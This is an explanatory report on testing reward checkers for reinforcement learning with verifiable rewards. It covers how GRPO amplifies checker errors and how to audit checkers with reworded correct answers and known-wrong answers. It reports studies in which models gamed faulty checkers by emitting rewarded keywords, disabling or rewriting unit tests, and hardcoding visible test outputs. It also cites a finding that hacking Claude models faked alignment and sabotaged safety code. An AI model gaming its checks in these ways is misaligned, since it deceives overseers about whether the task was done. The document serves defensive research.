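# Testing reward checkers with wrong answers and paraphrases before reinforcement learning

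## How an automatic checker turns an answer into a reward, and how it errs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program determines whether a response earns a reward. After the model responds to a prompt, a checker (most papers say "verifier") compares the final answer with a stored one or, if the response is code, runs it against tests. The term dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models. The older method trained a second model to predict which responses people prefer and used its scores as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a fixed function that gives a set reward for a verifiably correct answer and none for any other.

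Such rewards are cheap and need no human labelling. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found plenty of evidence against many researchers' assumption that they are hard to game. Like other software, checkers have bugs, and a model that trains against a faulty one may learn to collect the reward without doing what the task asks, which researchers call reward hacking. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes testing the checker before relying on it, as is ordinary in engineering. The developer gives the checker some answers known to be right and some known to be wrong, and looks at which ones it rewards.

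Suppose a tank holds 33,600 litres and loses three eighths of its contents, and the problem is to find how many litres remain. One eighth is 4,200 litres, so the tank loses 12,600 litres and 21,000 remain. The training set stores 21,000 as the reference answer, the answer that the checker treats as correct.

### The reward loop

Training on the tank prompt repeats a four-step cycle, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rate or Fate?*. The policy (the model in training) writes several independent responses to the prompt. The checker gives each response a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm converts these rewards into "advantages", which measure how much better or worse each response did than the others. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

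The usual formula for the advantage comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of a response (a token is a word or a piece of one) gets the same advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, which *Tulu 3* used, needs an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's average instead, so that, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, the advantage depends entirely on a response's value relative to its peers from the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* itself applied the formula to scores from a learned reward model. With a checker in that role the rewards are only ones and zeros, and the arithmetic becomes very simple. For a group of eight responses:

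| Responses accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The table does not show whether a response is correct. If two of the eight responses solve the tank problem and the checker wrongly accepts two others, all four get +1.00, and training makes all four more likely. Gupta and Joshi say that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. It also reinforces a rewarded response more strongly when few others in the group are rewarded. A single rewarded response out of eight gets the largest advantage in the table, whether it solved the problem or exploited a bug. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and a single rewarded response in a group that size would get an advantage of nearly 8. Some later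 variants of GRPO drop the division by the standard deviation, which reduces this effect but does not change which responses training favours.

In the table's top and bottom rows, every response in the group has the same reward. Such a group produces no update, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt that it always fails or always passes.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, express the same blindness as a sum. The average reward equals the share of responses that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted, and training raises the total with no regard to how it divides. Suppose that at the start 40% of responses are correct and 10% are accepted errors, for an average reward of 0.5. If later 30% are correct and 50% are accepted errors, the reward has climbed to 0.8 while the model has become worse at arithmetic. (This simple sum assumes that the checker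 never rejects a correct response.)

### Inside a rule-based checker

The tank problem would normally go to a rule-based checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker as a large collection of hand-written rules that decide whether a predicted answer matches the reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides the checker's work into three operations, each of which can go wrong.

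*Extraction.* The prompt usually tells the model to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box or a line that begins "Final answer". The program extracts that text and ignores the rest. A badly written one takes the first number it finds. Ray deliberately built such a checker, and it would reward a response that opens with "21,000 litres is a first estimate", then subtracts the lost water a second time and wrongly concludes that 8,400 litres remain.

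In normalisation, the program strips away differences that should not count, so that "21,000 litres." becomes "21000". Each difference needs its own rule. Without a rule for full stops, for example, the checker rejects a correct answer that ends in one. Xin found that such simple errors were far more common in one widely used library than failures on difficult notation.

*Comparison.* The program now decides whether the two answers are equal. One checker that Xin examined compares the texts first, then compares the numbers within a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, and finally tries symbolic algebra. One ten-thousandth of 21,000 is 2.1, so for the tank problem this checker accepts every whole number from 20,998 to 21,002. If the reference answer were 21, the same rule would accept no other whole number.

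The rules do not cover some equivalences, such as Huang and colleagues' example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". For the tank, an equivalent answer would be "21 cubic metres", the same volume as 21,000 litres. Whether a checker is wrong to reject that answer depends on what the developer meant it to accept, so Xin judges each checker against a contract, a written statement of the answer forms it is supposed to handle. If the prompt asks for litres and the contract covers only litres, the checker is right to reject cubic metres.

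Even when the comparison works correctly, the reward can be wrong because the reference answer may be wrong. If someone had stored 12,600, the amount lost, as the reference, the checker would reject every correct solution and reward every model that misread the question. Gupta and Joshi list wrong references as one of four sources of error in the loop. The others are extraction and configuration, the checking logic, and any access that lets the policy tamper with the checker or its surroundings.

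A response that reaches the correct answer, 21,000, through nonsensical reasoning still earns full reward, because the checker checks only the final answer. This is an error if the developer wants valid reasoning as well as right answers, but most RLVR work requires only right answers.

### Error rates and J

A checker can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Ray defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that it rejects. Neither rate covers inputs on which the checker crashes or times out, so Xin also reports coverage, the share of inputs on which the checker returns any verdict.

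One number combines the two rates:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians know it as Youden's index. Take a checker that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. Its J is 0.7. A correct response earns 0.8 on average, a wrong one earns 0.1, and the difference between them is 0.7 again. That difference is all the policy has to learn from. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the relation as a straight line:

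expected reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

Here the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant term (the expected reward for a wrong response) and leaves a signal J times as large as under a perfect checker. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. Rad and colleagues show that the resulting advantage gap between good and bad responses is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If half of the responses are correct, the gap is about 1.41 under the example checker and 2 under a perfect one.

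J equals 1 for a perfect checker. When J is 0, the checker rewards correct and wrong responses equally often, so the update favors neither. When J is negative, the checker rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones, and training pushes the policy toward wrong responses. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that errors mostly slow learning down as long as J stays positive.

All this assumes that the checker's two error rates are the same for every prompt and response, and that, once the correctness of a response is fixed, the checker's mistakes don't depend on what the policy wrote. Cai and colleagues state both conditions explicitly and add that real checkers can break them both.

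### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A rule-based checker breaks them almost by construction because it is a deterministic program. If it accepts the answer 21,001 once, it accepts it every time. The only randomness comes from what the policy writes.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) base *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on the distinction between random and systematic errors. They define random errors as those that do not depend on the prompt or the response once the true reward is fixed, so the error rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors do depend on them. For example, the checker might accept any answer close to the reference, or any response that contains a certain keyword. The error rates then change during training, because the policy can learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers the error. Systematic errors also occur outside arithmetic. *Finding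 Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), which studies software agents, cites a user who read the source code of a checker applied to every run of its task. The user concluded that an agent told to delete a record could also delete unrelated records and still pass.

Only some systematic errors are useful to a policy. The tolerance that admits 21,001 probably does little harm on the tank problem, since a model is unlikely to get within two litres of the answer without mostly solving the problem. But if a checker accepted any response containing 21,000, a policy could satisfy it by listing candidates (33,600, 12,600, 21,000, 8,400) without committing to any of them. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

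J predicts this poorly. Suppose the untrained policy writes such a list in one of every hundred wrong responses, and the checker makes no other mistake. The false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, which looks excellent. But on a prompt that the policy seldom solves, the list will often be the only accepted response in its group, and it then receives the largest advantage the formula allows. The policy can learn to write these lists without seeing the checker's code because, as Ray points out, repeated reward is enough. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither average error rates nor J can reliably predict whether training will merely slow down, stall or collapse.

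Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. In a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly, they found that an audit of the checker alone, combined with a short pilot run, predicted which kind of failure training would produce. The two findings are compatible because the audit measured more than an average error rate, and the pilot measured how often a particular policy reaches the maximum reward, which can't be determined by inspecting the checker.

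### What the tests ask, and in what order

The tests check, for each prompt, whether the checker can distinguish answers that solve the problem from answers that don't. Each prompt has to be tested separately because an average hides failures on individual prompts. A checker with an excellent record over ten thousand problems may still be useless on one whose reference answer is wrong.

Waiting for training to reveal the fault is unsafe. Moya and colleagues compare a case in which everything the checker accepts is correct with a case in which some of it is wrong. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution in both, because correctness affects training only through the checker. So no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart. A person reading the responses can, but only by using knowledge of arithmetic that the record lacks. Responses already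 known to be right or wrong supply that knowledge before training begins.

The practice has no settled name. Ray calls it verifier fuzzing, after the software-testing method of feeding a program many awkward inputs. Xin calls it metamorphic testing of the verifier, which means rewriting a correct answer in a way that provably preserves its meaning and checking whether the verdict stays the same. Rajan, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, writes of auditing "reward hackability". Other work describes removing easy-to-hack prompts from a training set.

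From here on, "distractor" means a response that the tester knows to be wrong and gives to the checker to see whether the checker rejects it. Exam writers use the word for an incorrect choice in a multiple-choice question, but this report uses "wrong option" for that. The counterpart of a distractor is a paraphrase, a correct answer in another form.

Paraphrases are tested first because a checker that rejected everything would pass any test made only of wrong answers. Both tests take little compute. Xin and Ray ran theirs on ordinary processors, without training a model. The full sequence for a prompt is as follows.

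1. Give the checker paraphrases, such as "21000", "21,000 L" and "21,000 litres.", and count how many it accepts.
2. Give it distractors, such as 12,600 (the water lost), 8,400 (the loss subtracted twice) and an empty response, and count how many it rejects.
3. Find out whether a model can earn the reward without solving the task, for instance by guessing, or by a trick that fails once the tank becomes a grain silo and the numbers stay the same.
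4. If the answer is a program, run programs with known faults against the unit tests and see which ones pass.
5. Set the results against thresholds fixed beforehand, and keep the prompt, repair its checker or drop it.
6. Repeat the tests during training, on responses that the policy has since learned to write.

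## What models learn when the checker is weak

The training reward can rise while the model gets worse, so researchers who study faulty checkers choose tasks where they can also compute the true reward. They leave the true reward out of training and track whether it rises and falls with the checker's reward.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

The most controlled of these experiments uses sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An ordinary program can grade these sums perfectly, so Egashira and colleagues could add one fault at a time to a perfect checker and see its effect. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. With a faultless checker, both models improved from roughly 20% correct to about 90%. After training, each model answered each of 500 new problems 16 times. The table gives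 pass@1, the average share of single attempts that were correct.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% |
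| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

J is 0.5 for both random faults, yet they lowered the Qwen model's score by only 1.5 to 3.4 points. OLMo's score fell more, by up to 13.5 points. The "python" fault left both models far below their starting point, even with 16 tries per problem. The share of problems solved at least once in those tries fell from 86.2% to 4.0% for the Qwen model and from 75.8% to 21.2% for OLMo.

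Both models did more than add the rewarded word to an otherwise normal answer. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Soon nearly every response earned the reward, which left almost no differences in reward within a group to learn from. When the word was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an arbitrary number in place of its output. In one example, the correct answer is 79.637 and the response gives −33.054.

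A checker with the tolerance fault accepts answers that are close to correct. On the tank problem, a 10% tolerance would accept anything from about 18,900 to 23,100 litres. Under such a checker, both models learned to get close and then stopped improving. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer they gave. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay only above or only below the correct answer. This stricter checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it were worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it steadily pushes the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

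Even a tight tolerance can limit what a model learns. When they repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it collapsed at every tolerance they tried except one part in ten thousand. Even then, it learned less than it would have with a perfect checker. The checker that Xin examined uses that same tolerance, but near misses are much easier to produce on sums with up to six decimal places than on the tank problem.

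False negatives, even extreme ones, did much less harm. One planted fault made the checker reject every response in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept answering in English but padded its responses with repeated words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic, because the checker still required a correct answer.

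### Why one word did more harm than another

Egashira and colleagues trace the difference between "Certainly" and "python" to two quantities. The first is how often the untrained policy writes the trigger. The second, which they call conditional advantage, measures how well responses containing the trigger do on the real task. To compute it, they score a batch of responses with the perfect checker, convert the scores into advantages, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger.

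Suppose two of eight responses to the tank problem are correct. Under a perfect checker, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If "python" appears in three of the wrong responses and nowhere else, its conditional advantage is −0.58. If "Certainly" opens both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.96. This number doesn't include the faulty checker's rewards, but it shows what kind of work the undeserved reward will reinforce.

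To test the idea, they trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
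| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A model that writes "add 740.756 to the result" is usually in the middle of a correct calculation, so rewarding the phrase does limited harm. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt over and over without answering. Like "Reason step by", "Let me verify" had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer at the start. It faded as the model learned to solve the sums, and rewarding it had almost no effect.

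This explanation has gaps. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses at the start, so even the "rare" ones were fairly common. Single words followed the pattern less consistently than phrases, and one collapse began from a very low false-positive rate. A developer could compute both quantities before training, but only for a trigger they already suspected and on problems they could grade perfectly.

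A variation on the "python" experiment is harder to explain. When the checker rewarded the word only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues give no reason. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a conditional advantage that was too low, but this can't be right as the term is defined, because conditional advantage depends on the true reward and not on how often the faulty checker rewards the word.

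A more likely explanation is that solving the sums came to earn more reward than the trick. A wrong response containing "python" earned 0.5 on average, while a correct response always earned 1. At the start, only one attempt in five was correct, so the trick earned more. That changed once the policy could solve more than half of the problems. The result at 80% fits this explanation. In that run, the trick earned 0.8 on average, only slightly less than the Qwen model could earn by solving the sums, and training moved toward collapse at first and began to recover only after about step 100.

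Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to the perfect checker for some training steps. Where training had only stalled, using it on one step in ten mostly fixed the problem, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the model still wrote the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Researchers planted all of these faults, but policies also find accidental ones. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for software agents, reports that an agent in training learned to overwhelm the language model judge in an early version of the checker. Gupta and Joshi's review includes policies that listed labels on logic tasks instead of working out the rule.

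### When the policy can reach the grading code

On coding tasks, a mistake in the permissions can let a policy alter the program that grades it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a small version of this situation around an arithmetic game. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It returns its solution together with the problem statement and the test, and it can change any of them. The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The true reward, which the researchers withheld from training, depends on whether the expression solves the original problem. A response counts as a hack if it earns the training reward but not the true reward.

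Of the eight models trained, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the loophole through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the game, although the loophole was open throughout.

Next they added a common preliminary step called distillation, in which a model trains on worked examples from a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 16,000 examples, but it occasionally tampered with the test when it could not find a solution. The researchers followed usual practice and kept every example whose test passed, which removed failures but let successful hacks through. Of the 15,599 examples that remained, about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

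That was enough to change the outcome for two of the six models that had behaved well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in 80% to 90% of responses at the peak of training, and they became worse at solving the game honestly. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked in fewer than 20% of responses. Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen the same examples, hardly hacked at all.

After distillation, all of these models still almost never hacked, so a developer who sampled a few responses before reinforcement learning would probably have seen nothing wrong. But when the policy cannot solve a problem, a single hack in a group of eight responses receives the largest possible advantage. Within 100 steps, the susceptible models were exploiting the test.

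The share of hacks in the training data also mattered. In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the distillation set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B, which had mostly not hacked when 1.2% of examples were hacks, eventually hacked in about 80% of responses at all three levels. The share of hacks affected only how soon it reached that rate. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at hacking in about 19% of responses when 5% of examples were hacks, and in roughly half at 10% and 20%.

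The examples also influenced which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the problem so that an answer it could compute became the right one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. When the researchers removed the hacks before distillation and repeated the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct run, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than with any remedy they tried during reinforcement learning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same environment with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations, and models trained with ordinary RLVR again quickly learned to exploit the test.

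### Hacking that fails, retreats and returns

A policy may try a hack, stop, and return to it later. Wu and Tang (2026) saw this in *From Rebound to Remedy* when they trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They gave the models write access to the test function but never told them to use it. A program earned half a point if it compiled and three more points if it passed every test.

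In roughly the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in a large share of their responses. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests still checked the answer and the models' programs could not pass them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that no program could fail, and this hacking dominated the rest of training. Both models followed this sequence with all five random seeds.

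Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned so little reward. To test this, they gave the models easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, still went back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

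By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its responses on test problems when it had access to the tests. A copy trained without access hacked in only 2.5% of responses when the researchers later gave it access, so the hacking came from training and not from access alone. When access was removed, the model trained with access solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the copy. For Llama, the corresponding solve rates were 1.9% and 6.8%.

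Wu and Tang describe the open test function as a stress test and do not claim that it resembles real systems. Still, their result shows how short trial runs can mislead. A run that stopped at step 20 would have shown some failed hacks followed by honest attempts, and a developer could easily conclude that the model had stopped hacking on its own.

### Random errors, and flaws that policies miss

Many checker errors do far less damage than this. Rad and colleagues model training with random errors as a single equation for p, the probability that the policy gives a wrong response to a prompt:

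rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. As long as J is positive, p falls towards zero, as it does under a perfect checker, but with a J of 0.5 this takes roughly twice as many steps. If p is exactly 1, the right-hand side is zero and the policy learns nothing.

In their experiments on Python programming, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts. However, the prediction of an equal end point assumes unlimited training. At the same J, false positives lowered scores more than false negatives did. Gupta and Joshi report that runs with a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker.

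Lv and colleagues, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), tested how well a model could learn despite incorrect rewards. They reversed the reward on a fixed share of questions, so correct answers earned nothing and wrong ones earned full reward. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%.

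This result may overstate how well training works with noisy checkers. Another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, which suggests that accuracy on this benchmark can rise without any information from the checker. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B also tolerated much less noise in Lv and colleagues' experiments. It collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Training usually works despite random errors, but that depends on the model and the training setup as well as on J.

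Some policies never find a flaw that would raise their reward. This was true of the six models in Khalifa and colleagues' first experiment and of Egashira and colleagues' instruction-tuned model, which never wrote "python" and so was unaffected by the fault that destroyed their other two models. Flaws that policies do find may be mild. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives in a real suite of coding tests, and Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests of this kind inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems.

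### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

Two studies suggest that learning to cheat a checker can lead to wider misalignment in a model, but does not always do so. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November 2025. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety work, in settings unrelated to the hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), by contrast, found reward hacking without egregious misalignment.

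Other experiments show a more modest kind of spread, from one task to another. Khalifa and colleagues took the models they had trained on the arithmetic game and gave them ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with a few tests visible and the rest hidden. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models cheated in a new way, by writing programs that returned the expected outputs of the visible tests, so their cheating was not limited to one particular trick. A language model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

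Cheating on another coding task is still very different from sabotage. Khalifa and colleagues point out that reward hacking requires only a loophole and enough training, whereas scheming requires a model to pursue goals that it conceals. They leave open whether the same contaminated examples could also lead to scheming.

Wu and Tang looked in their models' internal activations for concepts such as taking a shortcut or deceiving an evaluator. For each concept, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they expressed it, and used the average difference in activations as a "direction" for that concept. As hacking increased during training, activations moved strongly along the shortcut direction and only slightly along the deception direction. They conclude that these models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. The finding is a correlation in models of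 3 and 4 billion parameters, and much larger models may represent hacking differently.

However this debate ends, Phi-4-mini lost most of its ability to solve the problems it was training on, which is reason enough to test a checker for flaws before training.

### What makes a false positive dangerous

In these experiments a false positive did serious harm when it was reachable, repeatable and cheaper than solving the task.

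A false positive is reachable if the policy sometimes produces the response that triggers it. Rad and colleagues' equation implies that training cannot amplify a behaviour whose probability is zero, as with the model that never wrote "python". But reachability can change. Fewer than 200 examples made a hack reachable for models that had not found it on their own, and sampling from the starting policy would have given little sign of it.

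It must also be repeatable, meaning that the same move keeps earning the reward. "Python", for example, worked on every problem. A fault that accepted responses of a certain length was harder to use because the policies could not control length precisely, and in most runs the checker accepted fewer than 30% of their wrong answers. A wrong reference answer rewards only one particular mistake on one prompt, so it offers no general trick either. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that in a study by Zhu and Kang (2026), training with the model's own wrong answers as references lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

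Whether exploiting a false positive is easier than solving the task depends as much on the policy as on the checker. On the tank problem, giving a near miss such as 21,001 litres saves little work, but listing candidate answers takes hardly any. The list adds little reward for a model that already solves the problem nine times in ten, but it is by far the easiest way to earn reward for a model that solves it one time in fifty. With the same access to the tests, Phi-4-mini hacked on hard problems and solved easier ones, so a checker that has done no harm on easy prompts may still fail on hard ones.

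## Testing with reworded correct answers

The first test gives the checker correct answers in different forms and counts how many it rejects. In the arithmetic experiments, rejecting correct answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. But these rejections still push the policy towards whatever form the checker happens to accept, because correct answers in other forms earn no reward.

### The contract and the rewrites

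The developer first writes the contract. For the tank problem, it might require the final answer to be a single number of litres, with or without commas between thousands, surrounding spaces or a closing full stop.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, needed a longer set of rules for the experts who labelled responses to about 4,000 advanced questions in mathematics and science. Under these rules, "a" matches "A", "NaCl" matches "sodium chloride", and valid unit conversions are accepted. A response that derives the right result but then states a different final answer is marked wrong. The researchers refined the rules whenever annotators disputed a case, and a developer should expect to do the same.

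The first answer to submit is the reference itself, exactly as stored. Xin cites a finding by the company Hugging Face that one standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. If the checker rejects 21,000 when the reference is 21,000, someone has to fix that before the other tests are much use.

Next come the rewrites. Each one applies a rule that cannot change the meaning, such as adding a full stop after a number. If the contract covers the new form and the checker rejects it, that is a proven false negative, and no person or second model has to judge the answer. For the tank problem the list might look like this:

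| Answer submitted | Change from the reference | Should the checker accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | none | yes |
| 21000 | comma removed | yes |
| 21000. | comma removed, full stop added | yes |
| 21,000 litres | unit added | only if the contract allows units |
| 2.1 × 10^4 | scientific notation | only if the contract allows it |
| 21 cubic metres | different unit | only if the contract allows conversions |
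| 21.000 | full stop between thousands | only if the contract adopts that convention |

The rewrite in the last row preserves the meaning only if the contract specifies the number convention, because 21.000 means twenty-one in English but twenty-one thousand in much of continental Europe. Approximations cause similar trouble. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 85.71 for 600/7 among wrongly rejected answers, although the two numbers are not equal. A developer who wants to allow such answers should state the permitted rounding in the contract.

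The checker should also be tested on each form of the answer inside a complete response, formatted as the prompt requests. Otherwise the test skips the step that extracts the answer from the response, and Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

Testing with paraphrases cannot detect a wrong reference answer. If the stored answer is mistakenly 12,600, the checker will still accept "12600". The method works best for numbers and formulas, because for code the tester needs a second correct program, which takes more work to produce.

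### What four checkers rejected

Xin ran this test on 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from existing mathematics datasets, and Xin generated the rest because some forms, such as sets and intervals, hardly appear in those datasets. Xin then altered the answers using 43 transformations in 14 classes. Some transformations preserve the meaning, some produce forms that are correct only under certain contracts, and some make the answer wrong. Four checkers returned 307,420 verdicts in total. The table covers only the meaning-preserving rewrites within each checker's stated scope.

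| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the *DeepSeekMath* line of work | 95.2% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-stage cascade (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

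Math-Verify is Hugging Face's library for checking mathematical answers, and LaTeX is the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. The last two rows use the same library with different settings, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. A paper that reports only "we used Math-Verify" therefore omits settings that can decide the reward.

Most of the library's failures had little to do with mathematics. With either setting, it accepted ½ in LaTeX but rejected it when followed by a full stop or a line break. Hugging Face had blamed its missing 6% on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, but Xin's result suggests that a few lines of clean-up code would fix most of it, without hard work on grammar.

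The 93.0% figure depends on the mix of tests. About half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, and the LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these rewrites. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but sets made up only 2% of the test and so contributed few failures. On a dataset with many sets, these failures would be a much larger problem.

The scores range from 53.8% to 95.2%, but each covers only the forms in that checker's own contract, so the number of rewrites varies from 22,953 to 31,266. Xin nevertheless describes this as a comparison on identical inputs. Without the generated answers, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the text normaliser. The exact ranking therefore depends on which answers are included, but the gap between the two Math-Verify settings remains large.

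### Contracts and crashes

To decide which rejections count as faults, Xin drew up a contract matrix, a table of the classes of rewrite each checker is meant to handle. The text normaliser, for example, rejected every rewritten set, but it isn't meant to handle sets, so Xin lists those rejections separately and does not count them as faults. Deciding what each checker is meant to handle involves judgement, and Xin published the matrix so that others can dispute it.

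The checkers disagreed most on answer forms that depend on the contract. Math-Verify accepted every answer in scientific notation when set to read LaTeX but none when set to read plain expressions, and the text normaliser also accepted none. The LaTeX setting and the normaliser accepted every answer that ended with a unit, while the plain setting accepted half. A model that writes "2.1 × 10^4" on the tank problem could receive full reward or none, depending on a setting that few papers report.

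The checker's maintainer can use the matrix to see which rejections are bugs. The policy gets no reward for a rejected correct answer, whether the rejection is a bug or follows the checker's contract, so the developer also has to compare the contract with what the prompt permits. If the tank prompt asks only how much water remains, an answer in scientific notation is reasonable. The developer can make the checker accept that notation, or change the prompt to ask for a whole number of litres.

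A checker may also fail to return a verdict. The cascade accepted every rewrite it could judge, but it could not parse the other 12.7%, including every set and every unreduced fraction (such as 12/36 for 1/3). If the training code scores a crash as zero, a correct answer loses its reward just as it would after a rejection, but the fix belongs in the parser rather than the comparison.

If crashes counted as rejections, a checker that crashed on every distractor would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero without having judged any of them. Xin therefore ran each check as a separate process with a five-second limit and recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Where a checker returned no verdicts for a class, the audit reports "n/a" instead of a rate. Accepting every paraphrase doesn't prove that a checker is accurate either, since the cascade also accepts some wrong answers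 when the reference is a large number.

### How often checkers reject real answers

A developer can use rewrites to prove that a fault exists, but not to measure how often a model will run into it. Measuring that requires a sample of real responses and a more reliable way of labelling them than the checker.

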